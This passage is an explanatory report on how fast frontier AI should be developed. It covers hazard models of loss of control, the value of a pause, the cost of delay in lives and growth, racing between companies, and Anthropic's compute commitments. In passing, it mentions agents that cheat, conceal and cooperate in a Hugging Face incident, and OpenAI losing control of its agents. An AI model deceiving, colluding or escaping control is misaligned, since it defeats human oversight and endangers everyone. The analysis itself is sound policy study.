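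Unlike the rescuer in Singer's pond example, a company building superintelligence would also endanger bystanders. Singer's principle requires a rescue only when it can be done without sacrificing anything of comparable importance, and a significant chance of killing everyone clearly fails that test. A doctor with a promising but possibly lethal drug has a duty to develop it, but that duty does not permit giving it to a whole city without consent. Similarly, the prospect of great benefits is a reason to work hard on making advanced AI safe and to avoid needless delay, but it does not entitle a company to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

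## Would slower development be safer, and what would delay cost?

The duty to avoid needless delay does not specify how much delay is needless. A company that waits can use the time to make its next system safer, but the people that system would have helped go without it in the meantime. Nobody has measured how much a month of waiting improves safety. Several economists and philosophers have modeled the choice, but their models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions the result depends on.

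### How waiting can reduce the danger

Safety research can have lasting effects. A method for spotting deception in this year's AI model may also work on next year's, so a month of research could reduce the danger of later systems too. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds an economic model around this idea in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

The model follows AI through a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can do the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over that time. The catastrophe in question is a loss of control over AI. The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which this catastrophe strikes, provided that the world has escaped it so far:

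λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which builds up every month the model runs. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability, so its monthly size is k(F) multiplied by dF/dt, the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

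In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to S, so a year adds about 1.03. This multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, a reduction of nearly two thirds.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a company that stops improving its models for a year at the start of the period, continues its safety research, and then develops exactly as it would have without the pause. Without the pause, the hazard adds up to 1.386 over the whole period, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.386)). The knowledge gained during the pause cuts that total to 0.493. The existing model stays in use during the pause, but it is not yet very dangerous, so this adds only 0.018. The new total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability.

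The 75% and the 40% are both inputs to the scenario, so these figures do not show that a pause would work so well. Both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group said it was "highly uncertain" and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan then chose 0.086 so that a year's pause would produce the 40%. The calculation shows how a pause could have that effect if safety research were productive enough.

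Gan also runs a case where the risk at full speed is lower, at 25%. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that probability in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In this case, the pause cuts the risk to 10%.

The same reasoning gives the value of one more month of delay, which is the amount of future hazard it removes. For a short pause, Gan multiplies the knowledge gained in the month by the hazard still ahead, then subtracts the hazard of standing still. At the start of the period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as development continues, because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and the model already in use is more dangerous. It turns negative shortly before month 16 of the 18.

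### When slowing down makes things worse

If we learned nothing from safety research, S would stay at zero and the result would reverse. Slower development would keep each model in use for more months, so the state hazard would accumulate for longer. The step hazard would not fall, since its total depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast.

In the 75% scenario, a year's pause at the start with no learning would raise the probability of catastrophe slightly, to about 76%. A pause at the end of the period would be far worse, with a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month, because the state hazard by then is about 0.6 a month.

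A promise to delay development for a fixed time doesn't guarantee safety, because safety research may reduce the hazard too slowly. Gan asks what it would take to keep all companies' combined hazard below about 5% a month while delaying development by no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit, so research would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take 34 months, but development and the permitted delay together last only 30.

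The effect of a pause also depends on how a company uses its compute. If it moves its capability researchers' share to safety work, learning in the scenario runs about twice as fast, and a year's pause cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15% instead of 40%. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, learning runs at half its usual speed. The AI Futures Project suggests this second kind of pause as a stopgap because it would be relatively simple to enforce. Gan assumes that extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns, so that a twentyfold increase in the share for safety makes learning less than three times as fast. If that is roughly right, companies cannot make up for a lack of time with extra compute alone.

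Waiting also prolongs exposure to dangers other than AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year raises the chance of a safe outcome by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers lower it. That condition becomes harder to meet as progress in safety research slows.

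### Is there anything useful to do with the time?

Amodei writes that the question about a pause was always what to do with the extra time. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, but he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In terms of Gan's equation, he claims that a month of safety research added very little to S in 2023 and adds a great deal now. This is plausible because researchers can now study agents that cheat, conceal and cooperate, as those in the Hugging Face incident did, and no such agents existed in 2023. But as Gan observes, the claim doesn't give regulators a number they could rely on.

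People who oppose any slowdown can reply to this argument that if researchers learn much more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, they may learn more still from the models of 2027. These critics say that alignment researchers need to study the systems they are trying to align, and that a pause would limit them to weaker ones.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops this idea into a plan. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the finished system. Safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, because they could examine the system, restrict it and use it to help with safety research. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as the easier problems ran out. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and pausing briefly before deploying it widely. The AI Futures Project,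 which is far more worried about extinction than about delay, also wants most of the slowing to come late, when more capable AI can help with alignment.

During a pause, however, researchers keep the newest existing models and lose only those that nobody has trained yet. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit of learning early depends on how much of the early knowledge stays useful. Gan compares a twelve-month pause at every possible starting date. Starting immediately is best if safety research is equally productive throughout, and even if it becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best start moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless along the way, and even then the gain is modest, with a 27% probability of catastrophe instead of 30%.

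Some evidence suggests that lessons do not always carry over. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, Claude agents found a method for supervising a stronger model, but it did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. Although this is a single result, it bears directly on the assumption that lessons carry over, which favours pausing early.

A plan to stop late would also be hard to carry out. In Gan's scenario, half of the gain in capability and three quarters of the danger fall in the last three of the 18 months. A company would have only weeks to recognise the right moment to stop, while its own models were doing much of the research. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, avoids part of this difficulty because training slows but continues, and researchers keep getting newer models to study.

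Developers can also use extra time to learn how dangerous a system is, even if they do not make it safer. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats evaluating risk as separate from making progress on safety. In Bostrom's model, developers test a system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan in the model is still to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. This is a reason to prefer restraint that depends on test results to a pause of fixed length, such as the six months proposed in 2023.

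### Would stored-up compute cause a sudden jump?

During a ban on training larger models, factories would keep making chips, and hardware and algorithms would keep improving. Writers on AI call this build-up an overhang, and Bostrom includes it in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. When the pause ended, developers could apply all the improvements at once. AI would then advance more abruptly than it would have at a steady pace, and society would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on consumer machines, which no government could monitor.

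The size of the effect can be estimated from Gan's assumptions that compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. After a year's pause, a company would have four times as much compute and could do research twice as fast. If it immediately resumed working as before, his equations imply that the 18-month takeoff would take only about 11 months, so the pause would delay its completion by about five months.

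Because compute grows, a company that starts a year late can avoid the jump by following the original, slower path. This takes one eighth of its compute instead of half, so it can give much of the rest to safety research or customers. Gan finds that a year's pause followed by the original path leaves a 15% probability of catastrophe. A similar pause, begun six weeks later and followed by a return to the usual share of compute, leaves a 20% probability. On these figures, the jump removes only a small part of the pause's benefit.

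This answers the objection only if some limit on research continues after the pause. Without one, each company would want to use all its new chips to get ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project adds that companies might use a pause to generate training data for later. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt that ends on a set date with no rules afterwards, and weaker against a continuing limit on the pace of research.

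A ban on new data centres would prevent the build-up itself, but Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, object that it would also deprive the rest of the economy of compute.

### The cost in lives

Bostrom makes the most forceful case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines the game is safe.

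His calculations count only people now alive and assume that they want to live as long as possible. In the simplest one, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, x would have to be below 33%.

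This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety improves, and it yields a simple rule: keep waiting as long as the remaining risk of catastrophe is greater than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90% a year, the best delay is less than two years, because the work is soon done. At 1% a year, the best choice under the rule is to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

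If safety improves by 10% a year, the rule is to launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. This threshold is high partly because Bostrom simplifies an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is lower because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%. The death rate of those now living will rise as they age, so the lower threshold suits delays of a few years better than delays of several decades.

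He tries many variations. If people care less about the distant future, or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, the best launch date moves later. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, it usually moves earlier. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also moves it earlier, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In most cases he recommends a pause of months or a few years once the system exists.

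In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His reaction points to a gap in the surgical comparison, since the patient consents to the operation but nobody has asked most of the people whom superintelligence would put at risk.

The models also leave out everyone not yet born, a larger omission that Bostrom makes deliberately. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising extinction risk, but put that analysis aside. The paper shows that concern for people now alive does not automatically favour a long delay, but he states that the paper alone does not support any particular policy.

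### The cost in growth

Economists have mostly asked instead how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a risk of human extinction. The working paper (Jones 2023) uses illustrative figures of 10% growth a year and a 1% extinction risk a year. Society decides how many years to run the AI.

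It should stop when one more year of growth is no longer worth the danger. Jones estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, and that this multiple rises as they get richer. With these growth and risk figures, the AI should run until the multiple reaches 10 (10% divided by 1%). How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth:

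- If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three.
- If extra income matters less and less, and its benefit has an upper limit, society should stop after four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%.

At a risk of 2% a year, society should not run the AI at all under either assumption, because 10 divided by 2 is 5, which is below 6. People with much lower incomes could reasonably accept more risk, since extra consumption means more to them.

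Jones notes, however, that much larger risks may be worth taking if AI also lengthens lives, because that gain is of the same kind as the loss and does not shrink as people get richer. His analysis agrees with Bostrom's on this point. Greater wealth alone, even enormous wealth, is a weak reason for risking survival, and the case for moving quickly depends mainly on medical advances.

Jones's simple model does not let the danger fall during a pause, so it cannot show whether pausing is worthwhile. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends Jones's work by adding safety progress during a pause. An August 2025 update reports that the original code contained an error and that, in the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

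Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be open to harmful misuse, when society learns about the danger over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up as people learn more. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage they cause.

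These results concern the use of AI across the economy, so they do not directly settle how fast a laboratory should train new models. They also depend on how society learns about AI's harms. If regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption may be better, as long as they can reverse it.

The cost of delay depends on whether it restricts the use of AI or only its advancement. During a pause at the frontier, hospitals and businesses would still have today's models, which most have barely begun to use. Fist and Khan argue that limiting the automation of AI research for a time need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and compute to spreading existing AI and to tools for particular sciences. Gan estimates how much of the value of AI services customers would lose over five years under policies that stay within his limits on hazard and delay.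 Among the policies he studies, the smallest loss is 4.1% if safety research is as productive as he assumes. Under a policy that also stays within those limits when research is about 30% less productive, customers lose 13% and get no service for the first two years.

### A break-even example

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose an AI system would prevent all of those deaths, and its developers could launch it now or a year from now. If they wait, 60 million people die in the meantime. But waiting also reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone, and each percentage point of reduction saves 80 million lives on average. Counting only people now alive, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by eight billion).

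Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| The launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so it may save nobody | 0.60 |
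| The year of waiting adds 0.1 points of extinction risk from other causes | 0.85 |
| Delay also costs survivors 1% of the value of their remaining lives, through slower growth or poorer health | 1.75 |
| 80 billion future people count equally with those now alive | 0.07 |

The assumption about medicine favors haste. An AI system launched today would prevent far fewer than 60 million deaths in its first year, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach patients, and many deaths result from accidents, violence and poverty. But a year's delay at the start could still postpone each later cure by a year, so it may lead to almost as many deaths as the assumption implies, only later.

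Counting future generations changes the answer most. Someone who gives them the same weight as people alive today will accept a year's delay for almost any real improvement in safety, while someone who gives them no weight will want evidence that each year of delay cuts the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. Once the remaining risk is below 0.75%, another year of delay can't reduce it by that much.

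Gan's scenarios easily pass this test. A year's pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 35 percentage points when it starts at 75%, and by 15 points when it starts at 25%. If the pause reduced the hazard in the same proportion from a starting risk of 5%, the cut would be about three points. A year's delay would break even at a starting risk of about 1%. That figure depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research, and would rise to about 10% if research were only a tenth as productive.

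Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a loss of control would kill everyone. If half of such catastrophes led to extinction and the rest killed nobody, a pause would have to reduce their probability by 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.75. This adjustment counts only deaths, but many people would consider a permanent loss of human control a disaster even if everyone survived.

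## Why do companies race when their leaders say the pace is too fast?

A delay that would be good for the world can still be bad for the company that makes it. Everyone would benefit from a safer system, but a company that waits alone may lose its customers and its place at the frontier, and its rivals may build the dangerous system almost as soon anyway. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that each company and country, acting alone, moves "faster than any of them thinks is wise".

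Racing here means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. A company's leaders can race while sincerely believing that everyone, themselves included, should go slower.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Imagine two equally advanced companies, A and B. Each decides once whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers in the table are invented profits, with A's listed first.

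| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is what game theorists call a dominant choice. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. A company does best by leading alone, next best if both hold back, worse if both race, and worst if it falls behind alone. Promises do not help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

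This table leaves out the danger that the companies' leaders say they fear. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies if either one races. Each company's expected payoff then falls by 40% in every case where at least one of them races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A races | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

A now does better to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2.4), but still does better to race if B races (1.2 against 0.6). Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 25%, because at 25% leading alone is worth 4 × 0.75, or 3, the same as joint restraint.

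Both companies keep racing because a company that holds back while its rival races gives up profit without removing any danger. That would change if a second company racing made disaster much more likely. If the chance of disaster were 40% with one company racing and 80% with two, racing together would be worth only 0.4 to each company. Holding back while the rival raced would be worth 0.6, so each company would do better by holding back whatever its rival did. Whether competition leads companies to race therefore depends on how large the shared danger is and how much of it one company can remove by itself.

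Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Because arriving first is valuable, they have a reason to skimp on safety. The danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's progress. But teams in this model cannot respond when a rival slows down. When companies can watch each other and respond, knowing about a rival's progress can make restraint easier.

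### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses how fast its capability grows, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one.

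Danger arises only when the more capable of the two systems is above the threshold. Both companies then face the same hazard, which may grow as that system gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Even if development pauses above the threshold, the existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. When both companies race, their profits grow at α − β a year, which is positive because α is larger than β. The discount rate r measures how much less a company values profits that come a year later.

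Suppose that r is 0.10, α − β is 0.06 and g is 0.5, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ a year. If both companies start level at the threshold, all their future profits are worth the following multiples of a year's current profit:

- Joint pacing, in which both keep to the threshold: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.07, or about 14.3
- Joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.04 + λ)

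With no hazard, joint racing is worth 25 and pacing makes no commercial sense. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard, λ, equals (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.03. Above 3% a year, or about a one-in-four chance of disaster over ten years, both companies would be better off pacing.

They still may not pace, because neither company can choose what both do. To see what each can achieve alone, suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.04, and the hazard is 4% a year. If each company had to make one permanent choice, the payoffs to the company choosing would be as follows.

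| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Company races | 16.7 | 12.5 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though companies do better if they all pace than if they all race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the result changes because companies can respond to each other. Under their pacing strategy, a company that falls behind races until it catches up. A company that tries to break away therefore gains no lead and gets the 12.5 of joint racing instead of 14.3. Above a hazard of 3%, this makes joint pacing an equilibrium.

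But joint racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 5% a year in this example. Below that cutoff, a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens does better by racing too. A company slightly ahead of its rival that slows from full speed to the speed of the threshold gives up 5% a year of growth in its own profits but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. When the hazard is above 5% a year, it does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows.

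| Hazard above the threshold | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14.3 | 16.7 | Only racing |
| 4% a year | 14.3 | 12.5 | Both |
| 6% a year | 14.3 | 10.0 | Only pacing |

The middle case fits what the heads of the AI companies say about themselves. Each company could prefer that everyone slow down but still race because it expects the others to. Public statements of support for pacing may do some good in that case, since the obstacle is the companies' lack of confidence in one another. In the first case, such statements would achieve nothing. Threats would not help there either, because the threat of a permanent race deters a company only if it values joint pacing more than joint racing.

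The companies may also have waited too long to pause. If their systems are already above the threshold, pausing means remaining in danger and forgoing growth until safety catches up. With a hazard of 4%, the model's formulas imply that two evenly matched companies would pause only if safety could catch up within about two years. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though they had been willing to pace themselves from the start. Amodei and Pachocki both say that alignment work is behind, so this limit may matter in practice.

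Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because keeping to the threshold then means giving up less growth. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the first cutoff would fall from 3% to 1.2% a year.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens when each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly races can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead because both then run at the same speed.

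How much this matters depends on the hazard. At 4% a year in the same example, pacing would remain stable with a lag of up to about nine years, so ordinary secrecy would do little harm. At 3.1%, just above the first cutoff, pacing would fail if the lag exceeded about nine months. Below the first cutoff, pacing is unstable even with complete openness, while above the second it can remain stable with any lag.

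Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, could shorten the lag by tracking research inside a company. Amodei's first step could then also help a slowdown last. To do this, the evaluators would have to let rivals know how far each company had got, which goes beyond telling a regulator whether a model is safe. Companies would probably resist, because their progress is among the things they most want to hide.

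The example's growth rate is far too low for today's AI industry. If racing raised both companies' profits by 60% a year instead of 6%, the first cutoff would be a hazard of 30% a year (assuming a discount rate above 60%, since the model requires it to exceed the growth rate). Companies with fast-growing profits may therefore race despite a danger that would make slower-growing ones stop. In the model, though, a company loses only its profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies counted any of society's losses, and an executive who expects to die in the disaster has a strong personal reason to count them. The model also has only two companies, and neither can speed up progress on safety by spending more on it.

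### How much does competition speed up development?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three companies in the takeoff period described in the previous section, using the same hazard equation. Each company develops its own system and chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of the systems destroys all three businesses. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership.

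Arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

Gan compares this race with a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once. The rule sets the same research share for all three companies, at the level that leaves them best off as a group.

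| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
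| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumed, as before. Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until racing companies choose that speed, then calculates the 69 months. The calculation shows how far apart racing and a common rule would be if a race looked like this one. It is not independent evidence that AI companies are racing at that speed.

The gap arises because a racing company will wait another month only for a much larger reduction in hazard than the common rule requires. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period by at least 0.0025, which is just enough to offset receiving the profits later. A company acting alone needs a larger reduction for two reasons. A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own loss, which triples the required reduction to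 0.0075. A month's delay also lowers the company's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075. A racing company therefore waits only if a month's delay lowers the hazard by at least about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

The danger is hard to divide between the contest and the neglect of shared risk, because each makes the other worse. A company that ignores two thirds of the damage gives three times as much weight, relative to the damage, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Moving from racing to a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 91% of that reduction if it comes first, and 39% if it comes after companies are made to count the full damage from their own research, for an average of 65%. These figures assume that the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If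 it is 25%, the average is 44%, and the neglect of shared risk explains the larger part.

A long-standing argument for joining the race is that a careful company can make the others safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top" by building carefully, succeeding commercially, and making safety something that companies compete on. He hopes that customers and staff will reward the safer company, which would reduce the benefit of racing recklessly in the first table. But a new competitor also adds to the pressure on everyone else. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three shortens the takeoff period from 28 months to 18 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. A careful third company would have to improve the others' behaviour considerably to make up for that. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*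 that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Suppose one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule while the other two stay free to choose. The other two also cut their research a little, from 50% of their compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

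Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if one company pauses while the rest continue, the world may be "no safer". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is true for a company level with its rival, because only the more capable system creates danger and the rival will build it anyway. In Gan's model, each company's own system is dangerous, so stopping one helps. Whether a single company's pause makes the world safer probably depends on the kind of accident. If the main danger is that a company loses control of its own agents, as OpenAI did, then the world is safer with one fewer company running them. The break-even test in the previous section required a reduction of less than one percentage point for each year of delay, so an 18-point reduction would be very large.

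Gan's formulas imply that the company that held back would finish about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty. Its rivals might not slow down in response, either. When the companies are nearly level, a small act of restraint leads rivals to slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but to speed up if the prize is relatively small.

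### Publishing everything, and auditing safety

Gan finds that the race would also slow to the pace of the common rule if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. Each company's research would advance all the others' systems too, so each would have to reckon with all the danger its research added. This is surprising because people on both sides of the argument about open AI usually expect openness to speed up development.

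The result depends on companies publishing all their findings immediately, which they don't do in practice. A company that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some work private still has a reason to race. Foreign companies outside the arrangement would also receive the findings. Releasing a model's weights is different from publishing research, since a company can release an older model while hiding what it has learned since. The theoretical model also leaves out criminals and terrorists who might use published findings.

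The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The accord could lower the danger if it led companies to do more safety work. To test this, Gan raises every company's share of compute for safety from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by also raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking compute away from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% if a common rule accompanied the same safety work.

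Gan stresses that the race continues, but the fall from 75% to 54% is slightly larger than the one a single company achieves by almost giving up capability research, and it doesn't require any company to sacrifice its position. The result is therefore a reason to want audits that increase safety work, but also to doubt that audits are enough. The accord does not require companies to spend any particular share of their compute on safety.

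In Gan's model, each company sticks to one research share, so it cannot watch its rivals and slow down when they do, which is how restraint survives in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This difference largely explains why companies can hold back without government in Fudenberg and Koh's model but need a binding rule in Gan's. Gan also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the takeoff period. The 69 months is what would suit the three companies, and it is not a recommendation because it takes no account of patients waiting for treatments or of lives lost in a catastrophe.

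How much the contest matters also depends on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the neglect of shared risk are enough to make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even with no prize for being first. Many AI researchers estimate a lower risk than that.

### Investors and long contracts for compute

The prize in these models stands for real money, much of which the companies have already promised to spend. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and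 it expects to incur about half the total before the end of 2030.

Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, but the company has little guarantee of keeping that revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300% from a year earlier. Revenue for the year had reached $33.2 billion by the end of September, according to EconoTimes, so the third quarter brought in about $17 billion. A full year at that rate would yield about $68 billion, slightly less than the computing and other commitments due, which don't include staff pay.

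Most customers pay by usage, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It told prospective investors that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

The contracts vary in how binding they are. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). But either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their deal, worth nearly $45 billion over three years, on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

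None of the reported contract terms require Anthropic to use the chips to train more capable models. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. If it slowed its research, it could in principle sell much of the research capacity to customers and keep paying its bills, but it would need to find enough customers. Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, and that too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. A company whose models fell behind would risk having too much, since its customers could move to a better model while its bills stayed the same. If every company slowed down, customers would have no better model to move to. The contracts are therefore a much greater obstacle to unilateral restraint than to a common rule, though even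 a common rule could hurt a company that had counted on better models to bring in new business.

Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors will not let AI companies slow down because the money behind AI "bets on speed." Axios reported in the summer that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth was in those shares. Many households would lose money if investors reacted badly to a slowdown, so politicians also have a reason to avoid one.

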